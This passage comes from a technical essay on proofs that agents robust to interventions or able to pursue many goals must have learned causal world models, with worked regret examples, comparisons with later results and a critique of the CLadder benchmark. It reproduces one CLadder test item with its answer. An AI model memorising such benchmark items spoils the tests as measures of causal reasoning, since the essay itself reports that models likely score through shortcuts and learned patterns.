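This switch point is 5/9 (about 0.56) in world A and 5/6 (about 0.83) in world B. For example, if the tester announces a q of 0.7, an engineer with zero regret guesses "on" in world A, where the pump runs 63 per cent of the time, and "off" in world B, where it runs 42 per cent of the time. The tester can locate the switch point by trying many random values of q and counting how often the engineer guesses "off", and can then use the formula to calculate p.

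The same method works for any task that meets the assumptions. The expected utility of each action is a straight line in q, so two actions change places at most once. Call the action that is better under the second intervention the old action, and the one that replaces it as q rises the new action. Let Δ₀ be the advantage of the old action over the new one under the second intervention, and Δ₁ its advantage under the first, which is negative. Then

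$$q_{\text{switch}} = \frac{1}{1 - \Delta_1/\Delta_0}$$

The second intervention fixes every variable, so the tester can calculate Δ₀ from the utility function. After observing the switch point, the tester can solve for Δ₁, which depends on the unknown probabilities. In the pump example, Δ₀ is 1 and Δ₁ is 1 − 2p.

Next, the tester fixes the light off. In world A the pump now runs with probability 0.3 and the engineer guesses "off", so the tester mixes this intervention with do(X = 0, Y = 1), which makes "on" the right guess. The guess "off" earns 0.7q, and the switch point is 5/7. In world B the engineer still guesses "on", so the tester uses do(X = 0, Y = 0), and the switch point is again 5/6. The tester now knows that in world A the pump runs with probability 0.9 when the light is fixed on and 0.3 when it is fixed off, while in world B the probability is 0.6 either way. So the light causes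 the pump to run in world A but not in world B.

The tester can then work upstream and use the engineer's guesses to find out how often the light is on in world A, even though the engineer never sees the light. The tester leaves the light to its usual controls and mixes this ordinary situation with do(Y = 0). The engineer switches at 5/6, so the pump runs 60 per cent of the time on ordinary days. If the light is on a fraction x of the time, then 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.6, and x is 0.5.

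The full proof repeats this step along every chain of causes. It starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and moves on to their causes, holding fixed all variables outside the chain. To find the direct causes of a variable, the tester changes each of the other variables in turn while holding the rest fixed. If a variable has more than two values, the tester uses a local intervention that keeps one value and merges all the others into a second, which leaves only one unknown probability to solve for.

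### Arrows that lead only to the agent

So far the tester knows that in world B the light doesn't affect the pump. But that is also true in world C, where a hidden timer controls both, and it would be true of a light connected to nothing. As long as the engineer can't see the light, no guess depends on it, so in world B it has no influence on the utility. To find the arrow from the pump (Y) to the light (X), the tester has to let the engineer see the light.

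The tester then holds the pump on, lets the light respond, and mixes this with do(X = 1, Y = 0). Only the guesses made when the light is on matter. In world B, the pump turns the light on with probability 0.75, so the engineer sees the light on with the pump running with probability 0.75q, and with the pump off with probability 1 − q. These are equal at q = 4/7, which is the switch point. When the tester instead holds the pump off and mixes that with do(X = 1, Y = 1), the light comes on with probability only 0.125, and the switch point is 8/9. In world A, the light is on half the time whatever the tester does to the pump, so both switch points are 2/3.

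| Test | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fixed on, engineer can't see it | 5/9 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Light fixed off, engineer can't see it | 5/7 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Pump fixed on, engineer sees light on | 2/3 | 4/7 | 2/3 |
| Pump fixed off, engineer sees light on | 2/3 | 8/9 | 2/3 |

Together, the four switch points distinguish all three worlds, which the engineer's log could not do. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the engineer made these decisions under interventions.

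World C also shows why the list of variables must include common causes. A tester who listed only the light and the pump would correctly conclude that neither causes the other. But the model would omit the timer, so the tester would predict that the two match on half of ordinary days, when they actually match on 80 per cent.

### What tolerated regret costs

A real agent won't switch at exactly the right point. For a given q, the worse guess in the first test has a regret of |1 − 2qp|. An engineer allowed a regret of δ may make either guess wherever |1 − 2qp| is at most δ, so the switch can come anywhere from (1 − δ)/(2p) to (1 + δ)/(2p).

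| Regret allowed | Possible switch points in world A | Possible switch points in world B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.54 to 0.57 | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 to 0.61 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 to 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.00 |

At a regret of 0.2, the two ranges meet at 2/3. An engineer who switches at 2/3 stays within the regret bound in both worlds, but the tester calculates p as 0.75, which is wrong in both.

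The test with the light fixed off can separate the two worlds at a higher regret. Suppose the tester uses do(X = 0) with probability 10/11 and do(X = 0, Y = 1) with probability 1/11. The best guess is "off" in world A and "on" in world B, and the wrong guess has a regret of 3/11, or about 0.27, in either world. An engineer with less regret than that must guess differently in the two worlds. Once the allowed regret reaches 3/11, no mixture of local interventions can separate the worlds while the light stays hidden, because the same policy can meet the bound in both worlds under every such mixture.

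That allowance is generous, since an engineer who always guesses "off" when "on" is better has a regret of only 0.2 on ordinary days. But the tester here had only two fully specified worlds to choose between. If the tester doesn't know the probabilities in advance, each switch point gives only a range of possible values for p, and the tester can be certain of the arrow only if the ranges for the light fixed on and the light fixed off don't overlap. In world A, they don't overlap for any regret below about 0.23.

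Richens and Everitt's proof uses this rule of non-overlapping ranges, so the reconstructed graph has no false arrows. The rule misses an arrow when the effect it represents is small compared with the agent's regret. If fixing the light on rather than off raised the pump's probability of running only from 0.60 to 0.62, the rule could miss the arrow for an agent with a regret of 0.05.

Weak arrows also magnify errors in the estimates for variables further upstream. In world A, an error of 0.01 in how often the pump runs becomes an error of about 0.017 in how often the light is on. If the light changed the pump's probability only from 0.58 to 0.62, the same error of 0.01 would become 0.25. Theorem 2 guarantees that errors grow in proportion to regret when regret is small enough. But both the rate of growth and the level of regret that counts as small enough depend on the environment, which the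 tester doesn't know beforehand.

### Three unstated assumptions

*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* identifies three further assumptions in Theorem 2 that the original paper leaves unstated. One is that the agent doesn't choose at random. If agents may randomise in the pump example, a single policy can meet the regret bound in both worlds once the bound reaches about 0.10 on the first test, rather than 0.2, and about 0.14 on the test with the light fixed off, rather than 0.27. On the first test, for example, if q is 0.68 and the engineer guesses "on" 55 per cent of the time, the average regret is about 0.10 in both worlds.

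Another assumption is that the regret bound holds separately for each thing the agent might see, rather than on average. It appears to be unnecessary. The regret when the light is on, multiplied by how often it is on, can't exceed the total regret, and the paper's final error bounds require only this inequality.

The last assumption is that an agent with some regret makes the same sequence of switches as a perfect agent, but at slightly different points. In principle, it could switch back and forth between actions many times. With two actions this makes little difference, because the agent can do so only within the ranges in the table above, and the regret bound determines its choice outside them. With many actions, the pattern could be more complicated.

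### The simulation

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, with an arrow from X to Y or from Y to X. The probabilities were random, and so were the payoffs, which depended on both variables and on which of two actions the agent chose. The agent saw neither variable. It was a program that calculated the better action, rather than a trained system, and it chose at random between the two whenever the worse one was within the regret bound.

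They measured the bound as a share of the difference in expected utility between the two actions before any intervention. With a bound of 30 per cent, the method found the correct graph in about 90 per cent of environments, while guessing the direction of the arrow would succeed in half. The error rate appeared to grow more slowly than the regret. In the pump example, the two guesses differ by 0.2 on ordinary days, so a bound of 30 per cent corresponds to a regret of 0.06, well below the 0.2 at which the first test can fail to distinguish the two worlds.

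The simulation shows that the method can work with an imperfect agent, but it was a favourable case. Both variables affected the payoff directly, so errors could not build up along a long chain of causes. The agent's random choices were also about as likely to be wrong on one side of the true switch point as on the other, so its mistakes tended to cancel out. An agent that always switched too early would push every estimate in the same direction.

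### Telling the agent what has changed

In all these tests, someone tells the agent which interventions are in the mixture and in what proportions. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* objects that this makes the agent unnatural, because real agents learn about changes through their senses, which are part of the same environment. The engineer in the first test, for example, sees nothing but still adjusts each guess to the exact value of q.

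One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that adapting without being told about the intervention is strictly harder, and the paper makes the same argument in a footnote. If an agent can keep its regret low without being told, we can turn it into an agent that is told and ignores the information. Both agents make the same decisions, so the theorem also applies to the one that isn't told.

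This argument is valid, but in many tasks no agent without the information could meet the theorem's conditions. An engineer who can't see or hear anything must follow the same policy under every intervention. Always giving the same guess, whether "on" or "off", has a regret of 1 when somebody has switched the pump to the other state. The best the engineer can do is toss a coin, which has a regret of 0.5 in each case. The theorem's shifts include hiding everything the agent normally sees, so the same problem arises for agents that can usually see a great deal. In practice, then, the theorem is about agents that get information about each change from somewhere.

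That information could also come from experience. The proof uses only the policy the agent ends up with after each intervention, not how the agent arrived at it. The doctor in the pain relief example might try out treatments on the changed population until they found a good policy. An observer could still reconstruct the causal model from the resulting policies, but the doctor would not have needed to know it beforehand. For this reason, Richens and Everitt base their claim about what agents must have learned on the case where an agent is told what has changed and cannot retrain.

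In that case, the theorem also limits what training can achieve. A learner that has only the log of ordinary days can't determine which world it is in. If somebody tells it that the light is now fixed off, guessing "on" has a regret of 0.4 in world A, and guessing "off" has a regret of 0.2 in world B. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to new conditions contains a hidden causal discovery problem, and that no learning method can adapt without enough information to solve that problem. New observations could provide this information. If somebody changes how often the pump runs, and the learner observes that how often the light is on changes too, it has evidence that the pump affects the light.

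### The good regulator theorem

An older paper, Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), appears to make a similar claim. It is about a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the response and the state together determine an outcome. For a thermostat, the state could be the outside temperature and the outcome the room temperature. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the outcome's entropy.

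Conant and Ashby first show that an optimal regulator produces a single outcome in each state of the system. If it sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could make outcomes more predictable overall by always producing whichever of the two is more common across all states. Several responses may lead to that outcome, but choosing among them at random adds needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed response to each state, and they call such a regulator a model of the system.

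This is a very weak sense of "model". *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the fixed response could be the same in every state and so carry no information about the system. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly. An engineer who hears the pump and reports what they hear is a good regulator because the guess is always right, but one who always reports the opposite is equally good by this standard, since always being wrong is just as predictable. Neither needs to know anything about the wiring. Richens and Everitt's second assumption excludes this task, and their theorem recovers the causal graph and its probabilities rather than a fixed response to each state.

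In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) repaired the older result by changing its conditions. His regulator receives some information about the system, stores part of it, and later receives a second piece of information that determines which of many "games" it must play. It stores as little as it can while still playing every game optimally. If the games are varied enough, any two different probability distributions over the system's states require different play in at least one game. The regulator must then store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the first piece of information.

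The variety of games has a similar effect to the variety of interventions in Richens and Everitt's theorem, since an agent that must be ready for many situations can't ignore the differences between them. But Wentworth's regulator ends up with probabilities of states, which don't determine causes, as the example of the pump's log shows. On the other hand, his result is about what the regulator stores, whereas Richens and Everitt's is about what an observer can infer from an agent's choices. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) are more explicit about the observer's role in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They note that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, and prove a version of the theorem in which the model is an observer's interpretation of the agent.

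## Do later proofs cover agents that act, plan and see only part of the world?

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers an agent that makes one decision, doesn't change its environment by deciding, and chooses well under every mixture of local interventions that a tester announces. A language model that repairs a program or books a flight takes many actions, each of which changes what it faces next, and it sees only part of the computer system it works in. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers proved related results for agents more like this, but these results either strengthen another condition or show only that the agent has a less complete model.

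### Actions that change the environment

Ceriscioli and Mohan proved that robust agents must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect the environment. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the example of a program that controls a lawn sprinkler. The program is given the month, which affects the chance of rain. It earns a reward if the grass is wet and is penalised for using the sprinkler. Using the sprinkler affects the utility by wetting the grass, an indirect effect that the original theorem doesn't allow.

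In their method, the tester still looks for switch points. Suppose that in world A, where the light starts the pump, the engineer types each guess into a console wired to the light, so the guess can turn the light on or off. If the tester holds the light on or off, the console can no longer affect the pump. The engineer then switches at 5/9 with the light on and at 5/7 with the light off, as before, and the tester learns that the light starts the pump.

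But the tester can't work out what the console does to the light. Suppose the light comes on with probability a after a guess of "on" and with probability b after a guess of "off". Then "on" is right with probability 0.3 + 0.6a, and "off" is right with probability 0.7 − 0.6b. The advantage of guessing "on" is 0.6(a + b) − 0.4, which depends only on a + b. It is 0.2 both for a console that does nothing (a = b = 0.5) and for one that makes most guesses come true (a = 0.9, b = 0.1). The best guess is the same with either console under every mixture of local interventions, so an engineer can be perfectly robust without knowing which console they have.

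Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the tester already knows which variables the action directly affects, what else directly causes those variables, and how probable their values are given all these causes. They also assume that the tester knows what the agent sees and all the arrows among these variables. In the sprinkler example, the tester would therefore already know the entire causal graph, and would only have to recover how likely each month is and how likely rain is in each month.

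The workshop paper also requires that no single action be best for every setting of the other variables that directly affect the utility. The sprinkler task fails this condition because, whether we fix the grass as wet or dry, leaving the sprinkler off is better since it avoids the penalty. Ceriscioli and Mohan use the sprinkler task only to introduce this kind of task, and run their algorithm on other examples. But the condition also excludes any other task in which acting carries a penalty and its only benefit comes through its effects on other variables, which describes much of what people want agents to do.

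The agent's policy must also be optimal under every mixture. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) lists agents with only bounded performance among the settings that new algorithms might cover. The existing algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. In AIhub's *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli said that the algorithm mainly serves a theoretical purpose and that nobody yet has a scalable version for practical use.

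The method extends to decisions over time. The tester treats two successive moments as one causal graph, holds the agent's earlier decision rule fixed, and uses the later decisions to infer how variables affect each other within a moment and from one moment to the next. This works if causes operate in the same way at every moment. For example, irrigation may appear to have no effect on soil moisture on two days in the rainy season because the soil is already saturated, so a tester who examined only those days would miss its effect in the dry season.

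### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues keep the environment the same and vary the goal instead. Their agent moves among a finite number of states. In each state it chooses an action, and each possible next state then has a fixed probability. The tester wants to recover these transition probabilities, which make up the model. The agent sees the whole state, never chooses at random, and can eventually get from any state to any other.

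A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to some maximum depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof relies on either-or goals, which an agent can meet in either of two ways. Suppose an agent operates a machine whose start button starts the pump with an unknown probability p. The tester has it ring a bell or sound a buzzer, then press the button 25 times. The agent succeeds if the pump starts at most k times after it chose the bell, or more than k times after it chose the buzzer. When k is 25, it should ring the bell, because the pump can't start more than 25 times. When k is 0, it should sound the buzzer unless p is very small.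 The tester raises k from 0 to 25 and notes the value at which the agent switches from the buzzer to the bell. A perfect agent switches at the median number of starts, so dividing this value by 25 gives an estimate of p.

For goals up to depth d, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(d-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal with 25 attempts has a depth of 51, because each attempt takes two sub-goals (one for getting into position and pressing the button, one for the outcome) and the bell or buzzer adds one more to the total. If p is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most the square root of 0.5/(50 × 0.9), or about 0.105.

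The actual error in this case is smaller. When k is 11, the pump starts at most k times with probability 0.345 and more than k times with probability 0.655. An agent that rang the bell would have little more than half the best possible chance of success, but its failure rate requires it to have at least 90 per cent of that chance. When k is 13, sounding the buzzer would fall short in the same way. The agent must therefore switch from the buzzer to the bell at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. The general bound is looser because it must hold for every probability and every failure rate.

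Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success still gives an error bound of 0.105 if it maintains that performance up to depth 451. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the button starts the pump once in 100 presses, 25 presses will most likely produce no start. A perfect agent therefore rings the bell for every k, so the tester estimates p as zero.

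Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make the agents more competent. At every depth they tested, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the depth that the agents could handle. This is encouraging for testers, who will rarely find an agent that is good at everything, but the environment was tiny and the agents saw all of it. The method uses only the agent's choices, so a tester could apply it to a model whose internal workings are private.

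### Goals that end after one step

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain any such model. To make the pump start on the next step, it only has to know which button is most likely to work. It presses the first of two buttons whether they work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind can't narrow down any transition probability, which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

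This is consistent with the original theorem, even though the engineer there also makes a single decision with an immediate payoff. The tester could infer a probability from the engineer's guesses only by mixing two interventions in known proportions, which served as a scale for measuring it. In an either-or goal, the scale is the number of starts out of 25 attempts. An agent with one-step goals in an unchanging environment never has to compare a probability with a known quantity, so it only needs to rank its actions.

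Optimal behaviour for a single goal reveals little about the environment, even if the goal takes many steps, because the same behaviour is compatible with a very wide range of environments. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an environment with n states and m actions and assume that all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. They prove that a fixed policy that is optimal for one reward conveys exactly n log m bits of information about the environment, provided the reward isn't the same everywhere. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, the amount needed to record one of five actions for each state. Such an environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy conveys about a fortieth of a bit for each on average.

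### Causes and effects within the same moment

Transition probabilities are not a full causal model. Suppose the state consists of the light and the pump, and the agent's buttons only reset the machine. After each reset, the light and pump settle into a combination with the frequencies in the engineer's log. The transition probabilities are then the same whether the light starts the pump or the pump powers the light. An agent could pursue every goal perfectly without knowing which is true, but it would need to know to adapt if someone rewired the light. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

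The size of this gap depends on what the agent can do. If one of its buttons sets the light directly, the transition probabilities for that button include the light's effect on the pump, which then runs with probability 0.9 in world A and 0.6 in world B. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) states explicitly that if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, do(action), then the recovered probabilities can be used to answer interventional questions about that action. They still don't generally determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge their agents need.

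### Agents that choose at random

Language models usually produce text by sampling, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result on goals to agents that choose at random. Randomness can sometimes reduce how much an agent needs to know. In Cifuentes's example, a fast randomised test for whether a number is prime uses much simpler mathematics than a fast deterministic one. But Cifuentes proves that random agents must still learn the transition probabilities if their failure rate is below one half.

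The limit of one half makes sense for either-or goals, because an agent can have a failure rate of at most one half on them while knowing nothing about p. It could toss a coin to choose between the bell and the buzzer, and then press the button as required. The chances of the two outcomes add up to 1, so the agent would succeed half the time whatever p and k are. The best possible chance of success is at most 1, so the agent's chance is always at least half of the best.

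Below that limit, the tester can record which first action the agent chooses more often. In the example with 25 attempts, a p of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, Cifuentes's error bound is then about 0.19 instead of 0.105. The actual error is still 0.02, because the agent has to ring the bell at least 79 per cent of the time when k is 13.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, namely those that offer a choice between two sequences. With these goals, the error still shrinks almost in proportion to depth. By comparison, an either-or goal with 25 attempts accepts all of the more than 33 million possible sequences of starts and failures, divided between the bell and the buzzer. The number of two-sequence goals grows exponentially with depth, but far more slowly than the number of all goals.

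### Good performance on average

The agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment were good on average but failed at some goals. Nayebi proves a result for agents like this, which may also choose at random. He treats each either-or goal as a bet, and measures regret as a share of the best possible chance of success. If the better side of a bet wins with probability 1/2 + m, and the agent bets on the worse side with probability w, its regret is

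$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

Suppose the better side wins 75 per cent of the time, so m is 0.25. An agent with a regret of 0.1 can then choose the worse side at most 15 per cent of the time. But if the better side wins 51 per cent of the time, always choosing the worse side has a regret of only 0.04, so the tester learns almost nothing from low regret. Near-even bets like this occur when k is close to the expected number of starts. As the number of attempts rises, these bets make up a smaller share of the total, and the tester can estimate p more precisely from the agent's other choices.

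The guarantee is much weaker than the one for agents with a low failure rate on every goal. For 25 attempts, an average regret of 0.1 and transition probabilities of 0.5, the main terms of Nayebi's bound on the average error come to about 0.48, which is close to useless. With 2,500 attempts they come to about 0.17. More attempts can't bring the bound below 0.1, because an agent with this average regret could fail completely on a tenth of the transitions.

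### Seeing only part of the environment

Hidden variables are less of a problem in the theorems about interventions than in the theorems about goals, because the tester can set them even if the agent can't see them. In the theorems about goals, the tester changes nothing and can only observe how the agent responds to what it sees. Nayebi explains that the chance of winning each bet is then an average over all the hidden states the agent might be in. For example, two machines with buttons and lights can work differently inside while their lights respond in the same way to every sequence of button presses. The best actions are the same for both machines, so an agent's choices can't show which one it is operating.

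Nayebi instead derives a result about memory. Suppose a pump stalls after three runs in a row, and the agent sees only a light that shows whether it is running now. To bet well on the next run, the agent has to remember the previous readings. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret must keep track of such differences between histories whenever they matter enough to its bets. This requirement is easy to meet for a language model that rereads a complete transcript before each action, since the transcript already distinguishes all histories. Cifuentes also covers partial observation but, according to Nayebi, only for goals about things the agent can fully observe.

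An agent may also not know what has changed. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe an agent that assigns probabilities to both the current state and the possible interventions, and updates them as it observes the results of its actions. For example, a robot could start with the floor plan of one building and gradually work out how the building it is in differs. Ceriscioli and Mohan show that the mathematical property behind a standard family of planning methods still holds in this setting. An agent with a causal model can therefore adapt this way without being told about a change, but the result doesn't show that every agent that adapts must have such a model.

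### The limit at counterfactuals

These results generally don't recover the answers to counterfactual questions, and neither does the original theorem. Nayebi points out that this is true even if a tester learns the exact probability of every outcome of every action.

The probabilities can narrow the possible answers, however. In world A, the pump runs with probability 0.9 if someone switches the light on and 0.3 if someone switches it off. Suppose someone switches the light on and the pump runs, and we want the probability that it would also have run with the light off. The probability that it would run in both cases is at least 0.2, because 0.9 and 0.3 add up to 0.2 more than 1, and at most 0.3, the smaller of the two. Dividing by 0.9, the probability that the pump runs with the light on, gives an answer between about 0.22 and 0.33. If both probabilities were one half, as in the earlier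 pill example, the answer could be anything from 0 to 1.

Nayebi notes an exception when each action in each state has only one possible result. Knowing the transition probabilities then means knowing what every action would have done, so counterfactual questions have definite answers. Many computer programs behave like this, so the limit may matter less for a language model working with software than for one advising on medical treatment.

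### Goals in words and partial models

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive their goals in language. It starts from intents, which describe what should happen when an agent carries out an action such as picking up the red block. An intent is satisfied to a given degree if the actual probabilities of the outcomes are close enough to the intended ones. Affordances are the combinations of situation and action for which this is true. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is beside the block, but not when the hand is across the room.

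Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an agent that achieves a set of such intents across many tasks must have a partial model, which predicts the results of only some actions in some situations. The robot may be able to predict what happens when it picks up an uncovered block, but not when it pushes over a tower. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) similarly suggests that agents may need accurate models only of the transitions that decide whether they succeed. This claim is more realistic for a language model, but it is weaker because it doesn't cover interventions outside the situations that the partial model covers.

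Their experiments test whether partial models are useful. In simulated tabletop tasks, a language model judged which actions were possible and predicted their results, and a search procedure used these predictions to plan. The robot earned higher rewards this way than with a full world model. But the researchers used the language model's predictions directly, so the rewards don't show how well a tester could reconstruct a model from an agent's choices alone.

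### Conditions a language-model agent could meet

A language-model agent can meet some of the proofs' conditions, because it can take goals in words, choose at random and act over many steps. Some other conditions depend on the environment. For example, Richens and colleagues require that the agent can return to every state, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A tester could meet this condition in a simulated computer system by giving the agent a command that restores a saved copy of the system. Showing that an agent performs well on every goal or under every intervention is harder, because the tester can try only some of them.

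| Result | What the agent must do well | What a tester can recover | What stays unknown | Could a language-model agent meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceriscioli and Mohan | Choose optimally under every mixture of local interventions | Arrows and probabilities for variables that matter to the task, except those the action directly affects | The direct effects of the action, which the tester must know already | It can act on its environment, but zero regret everywhere is implausible outside very simple tasks |
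| Richens and colleagues | Achieve multi-step goals with a limited failure rate on each | Transition probabilities | Arrows within one moment, rare transitions, most counterfactuals | Possibly in a small simulation that it sees in full, if it doesn't choose at random |
| Cifuentes | The same, with a failure rate below one half | Transition probabilities, with a wider error bound | The same | Random choices are allowed, but the limit still applies to every goal |
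| Nayebi | Keep regret low on average over either-or goals | Transition probabilities on average, or only necessary distinctions in memory if part of the environment is hidden | Arrows within one moment, most counterfactuals, hidden workings | Yes in a suitable simulation, and a tester can estimate the average from a sample of goals |
| Khetarpal and colleagues | Achieve intents given in words across many tasks | A partial model of the actions and situations involved | Everything outside them | Yes for a limited set of reliable skills |
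| Harwood and colleagues | Perform optimally for one reward | n log m bits about the environment | Almost all the transition probabilities | Only where exact optimality is feasible, as in a very small environment |

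## How does answering causal vignettes differ from the decisions in the proofs?

Most tests of causal reasoning in language models use causal vignettes, which are short stories about causes and effects, each followed by a question. CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a prominent collection of vignettes with exactly calculated answers. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 380 citations of CLadder and more than 20 other evaluations that used its data.

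A CLadder story supplies the causal model that the robust agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem must already have. So a language model that kept answering CLadder questions correctly while someone changed the stories would differ from that agent, even though it might look similar.

### One vignette from CLadder

A computer program writes CLadder's items. It picks a causal graph, a matching story, a type of question and some probabilities, works out the answer, and uses templates to turn everything into English. Every answer is yes or no. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), which describes a method for generating variations of benchmark questions, includes an item about a married couple and their alarm clock. The prompt asks the language model to imagine a self-contained world with no unmentioned factors. In this world the husband directly affects his wife and the alarm clock, and the wife directly affects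 the clock. The prompt then gives the probability that the alarm rings in each case:

| | Wife doesn't set the alarm | Wife sets the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set the alarm | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Husband sets the alarm | 0.41 | 0.86 |

The wife sets the alarm with probability 0.74 if her husband doesn't, and 0.24 if he does. The question is whether the husband would make the alarm more likely to ring if we ignore his effect through his wife.

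To answer it, we compare the husband setting the alarm with his not setting it, while the wife behaves as she would if he hadn't. If she doesn't set the alarm, his doing so raises the probability of ringing by 0.41 − 0.08 = 0.33. If she does, it raises it by 0.86 − 0.54 = 0.32. We weight these by how often each case occurs when he doesn't set the alarm:

$$0.26 \times 0.33 + 0.74 \times 0.32 \approx 0.32$$

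The effect is positive, so the answer is yes. The question is counterfactual because it combines the husband setting the alarm with what his wife would have done if he hadn't. The stated probabilities are enough to answer it only because the prompt rules out unmentioned factors.

CLadder has ten types of question, and two types can have different answers in the same story. If we ask whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring through his effect on his wife, the answer is no. She sets it less often when he has set it, which lowers the probability of ringing by 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23.

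### A causal model in the prompt

To work out the answer in the intended way, a language model must find the graph and the numbers in the text, choose the right formula and do the arithmetic. This resembles Theorem 3, by which anyone with the causal model of an environment can calculate good decisions in it. In Theorem 2, the inference goes the other way, from an agent's good decisions to the conclusion that it had learned a causal model. A high score on CLadder could at most show that a language model can reason from a causal model given in the prompt, because answering requires no prior information about this couple.

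Suppose a tester applied the theorem's method to the story anyway, and had the language model guess whether the alarm will ring. The tester says that husband and wife have both set the alarm, but that with probability 1 − q someone has also removed the battery. A perfect guesser switches from "won't ring" to "will ring" at q = 1/(2 × 0.86), or about 0.58. From this the tester can correctly calculate the 0.86 probability that the alarm rings when both have set it and the battery is in place, but that number is already in the prompt. By Theorem 2, the tester could reconstruct the story's whole causal model with enough such tests. But the agent whose policy contains that causal model is the language model together with its prompt, and the prompt alone would explain why the policy contains it.

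A vignette could test learning if it gave evidence instead of a graph. In the pump example, the prompt might state that the light and the pump agree 80 per cent of the time on ordinary days, and that they still do when a coin toss sets the light. The language model would then have to infer that the light starts the pump. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) makes the related criticism that CLadder's prompts contain all the information needed, so a language model never has to judge whether the evidence supports a causal conclusion. Items like the original pump example state the graph at the start, so they don't fit the description of CLadder as mainly a test of discovering causal graphs, which Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024) give in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*.

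Reasoning from a given causal model is still a useful ability, because an agent that had learned the right model but couldn't calculate with it would make poor decisions. A language model that fails a vignette may have trouble with the arithmetic or the odd wording, so failure doesn't show that it lacks any causal model.

### Does the language model use the graph?

A correct answer may not even show that the language model reasoned from the graph in the prompt. Common sense is enough to answer the alarm question, since setting an alarm usually makes it ring. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model told to imagine a self-contained world may not do so. To reduce this problem, CLadder includes some stories with nonsense words and others that contradict common sense. In Clarke and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 answered 94 to 95 per cent of questions correctly, whether the stories were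 ordinary, used nonsense words or contradicted common sense, so common sense can't explain most of its success.

The way the program generates items creates other shortcuts. In many questions about the effect of an intervention, the answer depends only on which of the first two probabilities is larger and whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". Other questions are about collider bias, a false correlation between two variables that arises when we select cases by their common effect. The program sets the answers to these questions without using the graph or the numbers. The answer is always no if the question is whether one variable affects the other, and always yes if the question is whether it does not. Clarke and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features such as the first few numbers and the presence of certain phrases, and it answered 87 per cent of the questions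 correctly.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted the background and the graph from the prompts. The accuracy of five leading language models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without the graph, the questions have no unique answer, so the researchers conclude that the models probably rely on patterns learned from published CLadder items.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the remaining text often reveals the causal graph. The alarm prompt still lists the probability that the alarm rings for each combination of the husband's and wife's actions, and the probability that the wife sets the alarm given what her husband does. A sensible reader would guess from this that the husband's action affects the wife's and that both affect whether the alarm rings.

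In a harder test that deleted the probabilities, the models' accuracy dropped further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Some of the correct answers could follow from the graph alone, since in certain graphs one variable can't affect another whatever the probabilities are. But without the probabilities, a language model could only guess or rely on common sense to answer the alarm question.

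### The theorem's conditions

Even a language model that reasoned perfectly from every graph would not meet the theorem's conditions by answering CLadder's questions.

| | Agent in the theorem | Language model answering CLadder |
|---|---|---|
| Causal structure | The agent has to know it | The prompt states it |
| Environment | The same one throughout, apart from the interventions | A new one with each story |
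| Utility | A known payoff for each action in each state | None in the story, only right and wrong answers |
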